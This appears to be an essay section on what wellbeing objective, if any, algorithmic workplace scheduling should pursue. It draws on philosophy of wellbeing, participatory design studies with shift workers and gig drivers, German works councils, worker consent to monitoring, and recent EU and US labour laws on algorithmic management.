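The best reason to aim for satisfaction is that workers know things about their own lives that an employer doesn't. The picker knows what the overtime would pay for, how the pain compares with worrying about money, and whether she plans to leave in the spring. She takes all of that into account when she rates her satisfaction 9 out of 10.

A worker's satisfaction may reflect how little she expects. The economist Amartya Sen (1985), in *The Standard of Living*, describes someone who is "poor, exploited, overworked, and ill" but has learned to be content through religion, propaganda or cultural pressure. Sen accepts that happiness is valuable, but argues that it can't be the only thing that matters, because this person is plainly not doing well.

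In *Women and Human Development*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes Jayamma, a real woman who worked at a brick kiln in India. The kiln paid women less than men for heavier work and denied them promotion. Jayamma didn't protest, because she thought nothing could change. Philosophers call preferences that people have adjusted to poor circumstances "adaptive preferences". A system that aimed for satisfaction would find little to improve at Jayamma's kiln.

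Changing expectations can move a worker's satisfaction in the opposite direction to her preferences. Suppose the picker rates her old rota 7 and would rate a new one 8. After a friend finds a much better job, the picker expects more and would rate the old rota 5 and the new one 6. She still prefers the new rota, but if the employer introduces it now, her recorded score falls from 7 to 6. Sen makes the same point about goods, that using people's preferences to rank two options differs from comparing how content they were with each.

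Something similar may happen across a whole economy. *Worker Well-Being in Booms and Busts* finds that British employees' overall job satisfaction rises in recessions, while their general wellbeing, measured with the GHQ-12 questionnaire, falls. They become less satisfied with their pay and job security but more satisfied with the work itself. Any job may look better when other people are losing theirs, and the work may also get easier when there are fewer orders.

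Defenders of satisfaction can answer much of this by proposing better questions. For example, the employer could ask the picker to compare the two rotas directly. *Not all that it might seem* accepts that workers in poor jobs often report being satisfied, but argues that the data are still informative if researchers also find out why. One worker might answer 9 because they like the work and the people, and another because the job is better than their last one.

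Outsiders can also see adaptive preferences where there are none. *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, a LibreTexts textbook chapter by Ingrid Robeyns, describes the evidence for adaptation as real but limited. It draws on Serene Khader, who defines an adaptive preference as one that conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed in conditions that were bad for that flourishing, and probably wouldn't have formed in better ones. Khader also warns against mistaking a sensible trade-off, or a lack of money, for a flaw in someone's thinking.

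The picker's reasons therefore matter a lot. If she is saving for a long holiday and could easily manage on four shifts, she is probably just making a trade-off. If four shifts don't cover her rent, it is reasonable for her to want the fifth, but she probably wouldn't want it in better conditions. Her pay needs to change, and no satisfaction score would show that.

Nussbaum's interviews in Andhra Pradesh suggest a more practical test. Severely malnourished women in a village without reliable clean water had felt no anger about their situation until a government programme encouraged them to demand better. Afterwards they were pleased with the improvements and wouldn't have chosen to go back. An employer could let the picker try four shifts at five-shift pay for two months, and then ask how much pay she would give up to keep the shorter week. The trial would cost money, and people adapt to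 good conditions too, but her answer would be better evidence than a rating she gave before the trial, because she would have worked both schedules.

A system that aims only for satisfaction would grant the fifth shift, even if her pain were 8 out of 10, as long as her satisfaction stayed at 9.

### How the shift feels at the time

A hedonist would look at how the picker feels while she works. In *Is there a single concept of well-being?*, Alexandrova describes a debate between psychologists who preferred to measure feelings as they happen and others who preferred people's judgements of their lives as a whole. The two methods even gave different results for how painful colonoscopies were overall. Alexandrova concludes that they measure different things, so better questionnaires wouldn't have ended the dispute.

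Momentary ratings would probably show a problem that doesn't appear in the picker's satisfaction score. Suppose she rates how she feels from 0 to 10 every hour. A normal shift has seven hours at 7 and three sore hours at 3, for an average of 5.8. On a fifth day, her back hurts from the start and she rates every hour a 4.

Even with perfect data, the system's decision depends on how it combines her scores for each hour. If it maximises her average feeling at work, it refuses the shift, because the average would fall from 5.8 to about 5.4. If it maximises the total over all her working hours, it grants the shift, because ten hours at 4 add 40 points. Both calculations leave out how she would feel if she didn't work the shift. If she would spend those ten hours at home feeling 7, working them lowers her overall total by 30 points, unless the extra money makes later days better.

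Momentary ratings also leave out purpose. The picker may accept sore Fridays to pay for her daughter's training. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted, such as writing a great novel. He thought most of us would refuse to use it, because we want to do things and not just feel as though we were doing them. Similarly, an employer may be able to raise mood scores with games and music without improving the job.

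A hedonist can reply that purpose eventually shows up as feeling, for example in the picker's pride when her daughter qualifies. That may be true, but the system would have to track her mood at home, possibly for years, to take it into account. Momentary feeling is more useful for finding the worst hours of a shift than for deciding how many shifts someone should work.

### Health and the right to take risks

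Health is easier to defend because it matters on all three theories of wellbeing. Hedonists care about pain, desire theorists care about plans that mostly need a working body, and health is an obvious candidate for an objective list. But health is only one part of wellbeing, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes. This shared support also depends on defining health narrowly. The World Health Organization's definition covers "complete physical, mental and social well-being", which brings back most of the disagreement about wellbeing.

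A health target can also detect harm that a satisfaction target misses. In *Happiness, Health, or Relationships?*, Grant, Christianson and Price (2007) review research on management practices that improve one kind of wellbeing and damage another. When clerical workers at a large financial company received more responsibility, their satisfaction rose in the short term, but in the longer term they reported more overload, strain, fatigue and health complaints.

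Health targets have the opposite problem, because they protect people in ways they resent. In 1979 the National Hockey League made helmets compulsory. The rule reduced head injuries, but many players felt management was taking away their autonomy. Coal miners have often seen safety precautions as a sign of weakness. Grant and colleagues add that workers who resent a safety rule may stop following it, and then the employer loses their goodwill without improving their health.

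Being right about what is good for someone doesn't by itself justify imposing it. It is consistent to believe that health matters more than money and that the picker should be free to choose the money. An employer has a stronger case for stepping in than a stranger does, because the employer designed and profits from the work that hurts her back.

A health target also lacks an obvious stopping point. Four shifts raised the picker's pain from 2 to 5, so a system that maximised health would refuse the fifth shift and then cancel the others. Requiring only a minimum level of health avoids this, but someone has to decide how much pain to allow. And if workers lose shifts when they report pain, they will stop reporting it, leaving the system with only injury records, which are slower to show harm.

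The best response is to change the work instead of forbidding it. Grant and colleagues describe employers who involved workers in designing safety practices and improved health, satisfaction and relationships together. Other employers grouped tasks so that jobs were challenging but not exhausting, which helped satisfaction and physical health. For the picker, that could mean spending a fifth shift on stock checks or training new staff, at the same pay.

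### Autonomy and real alternatives

If workers want different things from a job, an employer could give them control and let each pursue their own mix. *A Capability Approach to worker dignity under Algorithmic Management* (Lamers, Meijerink and colleagues, 2022) develops this idea from the work of Sen and Nussbaum. In this approach, a capability is a real opportunity to do or be something, such as to learn a skill or stay healthy, and a functioning is an opportunity the person has taken up.

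An app for swapping shifts, for example, is only a means of choosing one's hours. To benefit from it, a worker has to understand how it works, have colleagues willing to swap and perhaps find childcare at short notice. Lamers and colleagues call such things conversion factors. If they are in place, the worker has the capability to choose her hours, and she can decide whether to use it. Two workers with the same app can therefore have very different amounts of control over their hours.

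Lamers and colleagues argue that workers should decide for themselves what a dignified working life requires, so they decline to draw up a single list of capabilities for all workers. Some people drive for a ride-hailing platform because they need the money, and others because they like meeting passengers. Software that always gives people the tasks they are already good at may suit someone who wants a busy shift but frustrate someone who wants to learn.

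The danger is that workers will accept work that harms their health. The picker may choose a fifth shift freely, in that nobody orders her to take it, but do so because four shifts don't pay enough or because colleagues who take extra shifts get better ones later. Software can also steer the choice. Lamers and colleagues warn that workers may not notice nudges, such as higher pay at unpopular times, and may believe that a decision was entirely their own. Adaptive preferences are also a problem, as the LibreTexts chapter points out, because a person may never take up a real option if she believes it isn't meant for people like her.

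A defender of autonomy can reply that none of these choices involves much real control. If the picker would lose her place in the queue for good shifts by saying no, she is in the same position as a courier who gets fewer offers after refusing one. Granting her request then does little for her autonomy, and the employer should remove the penalty. Her future choices also count, and a picker with a permanently damaged back can't do most warehouse jobs. Someone who values autonomy therefore has a reason to worry about the fifth shift without treating health as a separate goal.

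This reply is convincing, but it makes autonomy hard to turn into a number. A designer might settle for measuring the share of shift requests the system grants. The system could then raise that share by giving people bad rotas at first, so that they make many requests that are easy to grant. The designer would also have to decide how many choices this year are worth one in ten years, which is much the same problem as weighing the picker's pay against the health of her back.

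A system that aimed for autonomy would probably grant the fifth shift, as long as she could refuse it safely. It should also show her how her pain has changed and offer lighter work.

### The case for no wellbeing target

The cases for satisfaction, health and autonomy all assume that the software should try to make workers' lives go well. It may be better for the software to have no wellbeing target, and simply obey limits on pace, hours and surveillance and leave the rest to workers.

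The view has a respectable philosophical basis. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon doubts that ethics needs a general notion of wellbeing. He thinks we have no general duty to benefit other people, only duties to help them in specific ways, such as by relieving their pain. An employer might likewise owe its staff a safe pace, enough rest, fair pay and some privacy, without owing them a good life or having any authority to decide what one is. In the 3:16 interview *On the Science of Wellbeing*, Alexandrova complains that people burden wellbeing research with an "undemocratic and simplistic" ideology of the social planner. A scheduler that allocates shifts to maximise thousands of workers' wellbeing scores is fairly close to such a planner.

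The practical argument against a wellbeing target is that the system would need frequent data on workers' mood, pain, tiredness and perhaps sleep. Workers have little way to check that the employer won't also use this data to decide on promotions and dismissals.

Being measured may itself do harm. *Watched but not seen* (Jansen et al., 2025) analysed a survey of 3,089 employees in the Netherlands. The more strongly electronic devices monitored employees, the less those employees felt that others at work recognised them as people who matter. Monitoring by supervisors or colleagues had no such association. The survey can't show that monitoring caused the feeling, and a device that tracks output may feel different from one that checks the health of someone's back. Still, a wellbeing target would require more electronic monitoring, the kind associated with feeling overlooked.

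A wellbeing target also gives the system an incentive to change what workers report or want. Suppose the software detects that pickers report higher satisfaction after a message comparing their hours with those of colleagues who have worse ones. If it aims for satisfaction, it will send more of these messages, which may over time lower workers' expectations, as Sen feared. A system with no wellbeing target has no such incentive, although one that aims for output may still manipulate workers into working faster.

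Limits are also easier for workers to check than wellbeing targets. A picker can count her hours and, with some effort, her picks, so if her employer breaks a limit, she can point to the shift in which it happened. She can't easily dispute a claim that the new rota has raised average wellbeing by 4%.

The usual reply is that limits miss harms nobody listed. Suppose an employer caps shifts at ten hours and the pace at 216 picks an hour. The system still aims for output, so it may give a picker more heavy items from the top shelf, since no rule covers weight or height. Her back gets worse while the system stays within every limit. Lamers and colleagues also object that universal rules don't account for differences between workers. A pace that is safe for most people may be too fast for someone with an old injury.

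This reply is weaker than it looks, because a wellbeing target can miss harms too. Grant and colleagues report that individual bonuses can raise satisfaction while eroding trust and making colleagues less willing to help each other. A system that aimed for satisfaction, low stress, health and autonomy together might overlook that damage, because none of the four directly measures how well workers get along.

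A measure of effects has one advantage over a list of causes, though. A limit on pace protects the picker only from a fast pace, but her pain score can rise whether the cause is pace, weight, height or a badly designed ladder. The employer could get this advantage without giving the system a target if workers voluntarily reported pain to someone outside management and people added a new limit when reports increased. This version of the no-target view seems much stronger than one in which nobody measures wellbeing at all.

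Limits also don't settle how to use spare staff time. If an employer has met every limit and has another hour of staff time to spare, someone still has to choose between longer breaks and a slower pace. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point against Scanlon: people who can't fulfil all their duties to help others have to compare the benefits, which means considering wellbeing again. A defender of limits can answer that workers and managers should make this comparison themselves.

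Under this view, the answer to the picker depends only on the limit on hours. The system refuses her the shift if the limit is 48 hours a week, and offers it to her on the same terms as anyone else if the limit is 60. It has no pain score for her, so her pain doesn't affect the decision. She would have to raise it herself with a doctor, a union representative or a manager who can change her tasks.

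### Choosing a measure for the decision

The disagreement may be smaller than it seems, because a managing system never has to judge a whole life. Alexandrova argues that what counts as doing well depends on who is being assessed, in what context and for what purpose. A doctor, a development economist and a close friend can judge the same person by different standards without any being wrong. Alexandrova calls for "mid-level" theories of wellbeing, each built for a particular group or purpose. The one Alexandrova proposes for children has two parts: engaging with the world in ways that suit a child, and developing the capacities they will need as adults.

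A mid-level theory for warehouse scheduling could be narrower. The scheduler controls hours, tasks and pace, so the theory needs to cover how these affect workers' bodies and whether workers can refuse them. Measuring pickers' satisfaction with life would be of little use, because it depends on many things the rota can't change. In a call centre, exhaustion might matter more than back pain.

Gavran Miloš (2026), in *Capabilitarian Well-Being and the Limits of Contextualism*, argues against this kind of pluralism and proposes a capability-based framework instead. An employer allowed to choose a measure to fit the context could choose one that serves its own interests. A common core of health and real choice would make that harder, while still allowing different instruments in different jobs.

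In the picker's case, a fifth shift of lighter work at the same pay would satisfy nearly everyone. She would earn the money, strain her back less, and still have a choice. If the site has no lighter work, the positions conflict. A temporary refusal then seems easier to defend than unlimited picking, since she can make up a lost shift later but may not recover from a chronic injury. That argument weakens if she would lose her home without the pay, which the scheduling software cannot determine.

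## How workers can help choose the target

A picker who asks for a fifth shift usually has no say in how the software weighs her pay against the strain on her back. Her employer chooses the objective, often from settings that a vendor designed. The vendor has to please employers because they pay for the product.

It seems reasonable for employers to set the target, because they have to pay wages, deliver orders on time and answer for injuries. They also know which orders are due and which tasks can wait, and they can change a setting in an afternoon, whereas negotiations may take months.

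Employers gain from a faster pace while workers bear most of the pain, so employers have a reason to give pain too little weight. Managers also lack some of what workers know. A warehouse manager can probably improve the software, but can't say how a picker's back feels after nine hours. In the OECD's survey of managers, 63% of firms said they consult workers about algorithmic management tools. But TUAC, the trade union body that advises the OECD, points out in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that firms mainly consult managers.

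### Asking shift workers to build the model

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, tried to get priorities from workers themselves. After interviewing nine shift workers and two managers, they built a web tool and watched 25 other shift workers use it over video calls. Eleven of the 25 worked in fast food, and average pay was $14.07 an hour. Each worker went through three exercises:

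1. They listed the tasks their manager could give them, answered nine questions about each (on stress, physical risk and freedom to make decisions, for example), and ranked the tasks.
2. They rated how much they cared about features of a schedule, such as total hours or having the same days every week. Then they chose between pairs of schedules, 28 times on average.
3. They rated what should count when a manager decides who gets a shift, such as reliability, seniority or having had too few hours. Then they chose which of two imaginary colleagues should get it, 34 times on average.

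For the second and third exercises, the software estimated weights from the choices. It showed each worker these weights next to their original ratings, with a few options ranked by the model, and the worker decided which version to keep.

Workers wanted very different schedules. Students often preferred weekends and people with children preferred weekdays, and almost every feature of a schedule mattered most to somebody. They also disagreed about tasks. Of the 18 who worked as cashiers, six liked cashiering best of their tasks, five liked it least and seven put it in between. One enjoyed solving customers' problems, while another found rude customers stressful. Differences like these help a scheduler, because it can give cashier work to people who like it.

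Workers agreed more about fairness. Most would give a shift to the more reliable or productive colleague first, then consider need. Few cared much about seniority.

Workers' favourite tasks were less stressful than their least favourite ones, and offered more welcome social contact and more room for independent decisions. As far as workers could tell, the favourite tasks were no safer. A system that assigned tasks by preference might therefore improve satisfaction and autonomy and lower stress without reducing injuries.

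The tool was also bad at predicting which schedules people wanted. On choices it hadn't learned from, it was right 84% of the time for fairness but only 56% for schedules, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time. Yet 15 of the 25 workers preferred the learned schedule weights to their own ratings. One had rated total hours among her top concerns but afterwards agreed with the model's weights, which made it nearly the least important.

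Lee and colleagues see this as workers discovering their preferences. That may be right, since many had never had a choice of schedule before. But people can also see themselves in a description that doesn't fit them, and the workers paid more attention to the weights than to the accuracy figure. The model may have failed because it scores each feature of a shift separately and adds up the scores, whereas a worker might accept a Saturday shift only if it's in the morning. An employer should test such a model on rotas the worker has already accepted or refused before letting it write new ones.

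The researchers also interviewed three fast-food managers, who all wrote schedules by hand. All three would rather satisfy everyone's preferences equally than maximize total satisfaction, and they suggested taking turns when too many people want the same shift. One added that the fairest method would be to try several schedules and ask the staff.

Nobody in the study worked a shift that these models had assigned, so the study can't show that the method improves wellbeing. Preferences also change. A model of a student's preferences during term time will be wrong in July, and the Institute for the Future of Work, a British research body, repeats other researchers' warning about "fossilised preference models". *The Algorithm and the Crowd* describes a later scheduling prototype that combines preferences with worker feedback and transparency. The workers who tried it were highly satisfied with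 it.

### Drivers redesign the app

Lee's tool let workers set weights on factors the researchers had chosen. Zhang, Boltz and colleagues gave 24 American gig drivers more freedom in their 2022 study, *Algorithmic Management Reimagined For Workers and By Workers*. Most drove for Uber, and 20 said they needed the income for basic expenses. In focus groups and interviews, drivers compared pairs of ride requests and explained which they would take and why. In four design sessions, groups of three to five drivers then discussed five situations, such as an offer of a bonus or a false accusation from a passenger, and sketched features that would help.

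Several drivers wanted the app to remind them to rest. One suggested guaranteeing a priority ride to anyone who takes a break, and others wanted directions to the nearest toilet. Another driver imagined an app that prompts him to report his mood during a shift and later shows how mood and earnings vary by area, so he could decide how to trade one for the other.

Many of the drivers' requests concerned pay rules. Uber's "Quests" pay a bonus only if a driver completes a set number of rides by a deadline. Suppose a Quest pays $100 for 50 rides. A tired driver who has done 49 would earn the fare plus $100 for one more ride. If the bonus built up gradually at $2 a ride, as some drivers proposed, the last ride would be worth the fare plus $2, and the driver would lose much less by going home. This could reduce exhaustion without requiring the platform to measure it.

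Drivers disagreed about other changes:

- Some preferred long trips, because they could reach their earnings goal in fewer rides. Others preferred short ones, which let them get out and stretch.
- A few wanted to see a passenger's exact destination before accepting. More asked only for the direction and rough length of the trip, and one feared that drivers who saw destinations would avoid some Chicago neighbourhoods.
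- Many liked the idea of pooling their data to check how the platform treats them. Three wanted to keep the platform out because it might retaliate, while others wanted its staff involved so that they could answer questions.

The platform could accommodate the first disagreement by asking each driver. The second also affects passengers, who weren't part of the sessions, so agreement among drivers alone wouldn't settle it.

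Who took part probably influenced the requests as well. Drivers often asked for loyalty rewards, but 19 of the 24 had more than a year's experience, a bias that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. New drivers, who reportedly get the best Quests, might have defended the current system.

### Adding regulators and platform staff

Because drivers can design a feature that no platform would pay for, Hsieh, Karger and colleagues (2023) included other parties in *Co-Designing Alternatives for the Future of Gig Worker Well-Being*. They held eight workshops in the United States with eight gig workers, seven regulators or worker advocates, and five platform employees. In each workshop, participants considered five short stories about gig workers in difficulty, added their own solutions to a prepared list, and ranked all the solutions. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better. Each story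 had a different number of options, so the ranks are comparable only within a row.

| Problem | Most favoured | Least favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Driver with a sick child | Childcare programme from the platform (2.63) | Higher hourly pay (5.25) |
| Mover with no winter work | Suggestions for other winter work (1.00) | Unemployment benefits, or long-term planning by the worker (4.19 each) |
| Courier with no access to toilets | Map of public toilets in the app (2.13) | Stopping online orders at busy times (7.69) |
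| Courier attacked after a delivery | Security equipment, or workers' compensation, from the platform (3.25 each) | Banning deliveries to high-crime areas (7.56) |
| Online seller facing higher fees | Openness about the platform's decisions (3.75) | Pooling savings to fund a strike (6.00) |

Both worker workshops put higher hourly pay among their least favoured solutions for the driver with a sick child. The driver in the story couldn't work at all that day, so a higher hourly rate wouldn't have helped. Rankings depend heavily on the problem people have in mind, so this result is little evidence that gig workers don't want more money.

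Hsieh and colleagues report that regulators encouraged collective action and workers resisted it. Workers worried about losing income and damaging relations with clients, and one group was uncomfortable with pooling savings. The rankings show this split less clearly, since two of the three regulator workshops also disliked pooled savings and only one of the two worker workshops put striking near the bottom.

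Workers also have too little weight for their number, making up 40% of the participants but only a quarter of the average. The average counts each workshop once, so a workshop with one platform employee has the same weight as one with five gig workers.

Platform employees objected mainly to cost. One estimated that a single new feature could take three engineers six months, plus design and other work, and cost $650,000. That would be about 17 cents per driver for Uber, which had at least 3.9 million drivers in 2018 according to Zhang and colleagues. A start-up with 5,000 drivers would have a much better reason to refuse, because the feature would cost $130 per driver. Platform employees also feared that offering benefits would help drivers argue in court that they are employees.

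The researchers kept the three groups apart so that workers could speak freely. That was sensible, but it meant the groups never had to bargain with each other. A solution that all three like may still fail once they have to decide who pays for it.

### A negotiation in three German factories

*Exploring win-win outcomes of algorithmic management* (Milanez, 2025), an OECD working paper, describes an experiment in three German manufacturing firms. Workers, managers and works council representatives negotiated together over the design of a simulated algorithmic management system. Changes to the simulation could affect both the firm's productivity and the quality of workers' jobs. The participants were able to agree on a design.

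The stakeholders judged that this design would keep the productivity gains and also improve job quality. Their judgement carries some weight, because managers who expected output to fall had good reason to object. But it is weaker evidence than measured output from a working factory, and a pace that feels fine in a simulation can cause sore shoulders after three months. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the parties can agree on a design than that the design would work as they expect.

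All three firms are also in a country where employees have unusually strong rights over workplace technology. Managers may compromise more readily when employees could block the system. Milanez calls for research with more participants, in other sectors and countries. A firm could also run the agreed design on some production lines and the original on others, then compare output, stress and injuries over a year.

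### Works councils and binding agreements

A works council is a committee that a firm's employees elect. German law gives the council rights over technology at work. *German co-determination framework for employers (As of July 2026)* (2026), a guide by the law firm Covington, advises companies to check early whether a planned AI system requires the council's involvement. The employer and the council can sign a works agreement, a contract that binds the employer and applies directly to everyone it covers.

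This gives employees much more power than a design workshop does. The CHRO Association's *A Toolkit for Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* (2026), written for heads of personnel, warns that councils have "a veto, not just a voice" over AI that can monitor performance or behaviour. Ending an agreement takes months, so a company can get stuck with terms it dislikes, and employees can get stuck with a target that turns out to harm them. The toolkit recommends writing agreements for types of AI use instead of named products, so that they still apply when the software changes. Setting a date to review the target would also help.

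The association reports that acceptance is higher and work runs more smoothly when councils help to introduce AI. This may be because workers improve the system or trust it more, but employers who involve the council early probably already had better relations with their staff.

Greco (2023) describes research by Virginia Doellgast of Cornell University, Ines Wagner and Sean O'Brady on call centres at two similar telecommunications companies, one in Germany and one in Norway. At both, worker representatives negotiated limits on algorithmic management to protect employees' privacy. Doellgast considers legal rights crucial, but says that countries can reach this result in different ways. An agreement of this kind could let software report scores only for whole teams, or allow managers to use call recordings for coaching but not for discipline. Such rules limit what the system can do to an individual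 agent while it pursues the employer's objective, but they don't define wellbeing.

Legal rights don't guarantee a good result. HIIG, an internet research institute in Berlin, notes that companies often run AI projects globally, so a works council may have to negotiate with people abroad who don't know the German rules. In a wider comparison, Doellgast and coauthors found that negotiations over AI tend to be more effective where employers can't easily leave, where institutions support workers' collective voice, and where unions practise "inclusive labor solidarity". The first condition matters in call centres, where an employer that dislikes an agreement may be able to outsource the calls.

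*Building Worker Voice and Power in AI Decisions* (2026) compares how works councils at three German information and communications technology companies tried to influence the adoption and use of AI tools. Such case studies can explain how a council gained influence, but three companies in one industry can't show how often councils succeed or whether workers end up healthier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Worker Voice and AI Adoption*, a project on German works councils, describes the role of worker voice in firms' use of AI as largely unstudied. TUAC points to evidence from Nordic countries that algorithmic management does less harm where workers have substantial influence over company decisions, though those countries differ from others in many ways.

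Most workers elsewhere have no similar body. Only a minority of American workers belong to a union, as the advocacy group TechEquity (2025) notes. Employers can usually ignore requests from workers who have no union or council.

### Can workers refuse to be monitored?

A system that aims for wellbeing needs data about it, and employers often treat individual consent as permission to collect that data. In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) discussed this kind of consent with 15 people, including managers, software developers and a former union organiser. The researchers asked participants to imagine Amellio, an app that collects data from a work device and a wearable sensor and tells employees about their wellbeing. Using Amellio is optional, but managers encourage it.

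The researchers asked whether consent to Amellio could be freely given, reversible, informed, enthusiastic and specific, a standard that Planned Parenthood developed for sexual consent. Participants found problems with all five. Employees might agree in order not to disappoint a manager. They might not know who can see the data, and they might have no easy way to withdraw later. They might have to share everything or lose access to the app. In the United States, where many people get health insurance through their job, some feared that the data would affect their benefits.

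Objecting also carries risks for workers. One autistic participant worried that the app might reveal their autism to a manager, but wouldn't raise concerns that went against the employer's interests. The researchers had proposed a private talk with the manager as a remedy, but another participant saw this as "outing yourself as someone with concerns".

Participants disagreed about how serious the pressure was. One thought that offering the app to everyone would be fine, and that only singling people out would be coercive. Some would trust an employer with a good record, while others thought that even a kind employer shouldn't hold such data. One of the sceptics suggested that the employer give everyone $500 for a gym or a health gadget and not ask how they spent it.

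Several of the participants' proposals are easy to adopt. Employees could opt in rather than opt out, managers could be kept from knowing who joined, and workers could question the developer in groups. Participants also wanted an outside body to enforce the employer's promises, because an employee can't easily check them.

However, letting workers refuse more freely will probably leave gaps in the data. Suppose 20 of 100 pickers have serious back pain. If 80% of the healthy pickers join but only 30% of those in pain do, the system gets data from 64 healthy pickers and 6 in pain. It will estimate that about 9% have serious pain, when the true figure is 20%. Making the app compulsory wouldn't necessarily help, since people can hide pain or leave a sensor in a drawer. An anonymous survey by someone outside the company seems a better way to learn how common pain is, though the scheduler couldn't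 use it to identify which pickers need lighter work.

The participants were highly educated and mostly worked in technology, and those who gave their race were all white or Asian. Warehouse pickers and call-centre agents may well find it harder to refuse, because an employer can often replace them more easily. A union or works council can negotiate conditions that no employee could get alone, such as a ban on using wellbeing data in dismissals. But it shouldn't be able to consent to a wrist sensor on a worker's behalf.

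### Temporary workers

Temporary workers are easy to leave out when choosing the target. They may arrive after a vote and leave before the next one, and an agency may employ them while the warehouse's software sets their pace. Those hoping for a permanent job also have more to fear from complaining.

Permanent staff can't be relied on to represent temporary workers. In the study by Lee and colleagues, full-time workers gave seniority an average weight of 0.30 when deciding who should get a shift, while part-time workers gave it 0.10. Part-time work isn't the same as temporary work, but the difference suggests that people favour rules that suit their own position. A council of long-serving employees could easily agree to a rota that gives newcomers the worst shifts.

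Suppose a warehouse has 200 permanent staff all year and 100 seasonal workers from November to January. A ballot in March excludes a third of the people who will work the next peak. Weighting votes by hours worked over the year would give last season's workers only about 11% of the total. That may be fair for rules that apply all year, but seasonal workers should arguably have a third of the votes on the pace in December. The employer could ask last season's workers before setting the next peak's target, and survey new ones before they leave. This would miss people who quit after a few days, so someone should try to contact them too.

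### When a majority would accept the harm

Giving every worker a vote doesn't protect those who are outvoted. Suppose 80 of 100 pickers can work faster without pain and want a bonus for speed, while the other 20 have weak backs and would get hurt. The faster pace would win a simple vote by 80 to 20.

A different voting method helps only if the minority is large. In *WeBuildAI*, which provided the method behind Lee's tool, each person builds a model of their views, and the model votes on their behalf. This lets people vote on thousands of small decisions, but the result still depends on how the software counts the votes.

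Suppose there are three options (a fast, a moderate and a slow pace), and each voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the third 0. The pickers with strong backs rank them fast, moderate, slow. Those with weak backs rank them moderate, slow, fast. If *m* of the 100 pickers have strong backs, the totals are:

- fast: **2m**
- moderate: **m + 2(100 − m) = 200 − m**
- slow: **100 − m**

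The fast pace wins when 2m is greater than 200 − m, which happens when more than two thirds of the pickers have strong backs. If 60 have strong backs, the moderate pace wins by 140 points to 120, although the fast pace would have won a simple vote. If 80 do, the fast pace wins by 160 points to 120, and the 20 pickers with weak backs still get hurt.

Rules that most workers consider fair can disadvantage people in poor health. The workers in Lee's study put reliability first, which in the tool meant turning up on time and rarely canceling. Someone with a chronic illness may cancel often. The tool also had an item for colleagues who got fewer hours because of healthcare or childcare, but workers gave it less weight after making their choices. The researchers had explained the item, but they suggest it may have ranked low because it was unfamiliar.

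Sometimes the group doesn't need a common rule. The warehouse could offer a slower station at the same basic pay to anyone who asks, so that nobody has to reveal a bad back. Those who want the bonus could work faster elsewhere, up to a safe limit. If the slower station pays much less, though, pickers who need the money may stay at the fast one and get hurt.

If everyone must work at the same pace, a minimum standard of health protection should limit what the vote can decide. The 80 would lose a bonus to protect other people's backs, which is a real loss. But they can seek higher pay in another way, while a later vote can't undo a permanent injury. Occupational health specialists could propose the standard after talking to the workers most at risk, and a majority could then raise it but not lower it.

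## What the law requires, forbids and leaves to employers

Workers can vote to set a target, but the law can limit what they or their employer decide. It can set a minimum standard, forbid a measure, or give workers or a human reviewer a say. Several of the laws that do this are so new that most employers don't have to follow them yet.

| Law | What it does to the choice of target | Status in early December 2026 |
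|---|---|---|
| EU Platform Work Directive | Sets a health floor, forbids some measures and gives a say, for app-based work only | Deadline was 2 December; four of 27 states met it |
| New South Wales Digital Work Systems Act | Sets a safety floor for every business | Passed, but still without a start date in May |
| US state laws on warehouse quotas | Protect breaks and safety from quotas | In force in California and several other states |
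| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Forbids inferring workers' emotions | In force since February 2025 |
| California's AB 1883 | Forbids inferring workers' emotions | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| California's SB 947 | Requires a human check before discipline or dismissal | Starts on 1 July 2027 |
| EU Quality Jobs Act | Could do all three | Expected this month; no reported proposal |

### Floors on health

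Article 12 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), sets minimum protections for people who work through apps. Platforms must assess whether their automated systems could cause accidents, ergonomic harm or psychosocial risks, check that the safeguards are adequate, and take preventive measures. They may not use these systems in a way that "puts undue pressure on platform workers" or otherwise endangers their health.

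The Directive doesn't give a number for "undue" pressure, and a managing system needs one. Suppose an app allows 10 minutes for a 3-kilometre delivery by bicycle. The courier has to average 18 km/h, including time spent at traffic lights and on stairs. That pressure probably isn't undue if nothing happens to couriers who arrive late, but it could well be if they lose access to good orders.

Refusals raise the same problem. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes Human Rights Watch research in a dozen countries, in which drivers said they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings and put their accounts at risk. That looks like undue pressure, and a platform could remove it by not counting refusals made for safety reasons.

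The word "undue" lets a platform argue that some pressure is unavoidable. But Article 12 still sets a minimum standard, because nothing in it allows a platform to make up for endangering couriers' health with better pay or higher satisfaction.

The floor covers people with an employment contract and those whom the law treats as employees, but not couriers who are genuinely self-employed. The Directive makes employment easier to establish, because a court must presume it where the facts indicate that the platform directs and controls the work, unless the platform proves otherwise. According to Simet and Bacciarelli, the European Commission estimates that platforms wrongly treat one in five of their workers as independent contractors.

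The penalties are also uneven. Regulators can fine a platform up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Directive's rules on data, transparency and human review. This is the maximum in EU data protection law. It doesn't apply to Article 12, on safety and health, for which each country sets its own penalties, so in some countries a platform could risk a smaller fine for exhausting its couriers than for hiding how it scores them.

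A directive requires member states to change their laws, and the new duties generally bind private companies only once a state has done so. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other states had finished consultations or published plans, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia already complied with parts of the Directive. The day before the deadline, eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. The EU's Court of Justice can fine late states, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a different directive.

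Older laws still give workers in the other 23 countries some protection. In August 2026 Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. But workers in these countries generally can't yet rely on Article 12 against a platform that sets a dangerous pace of work.

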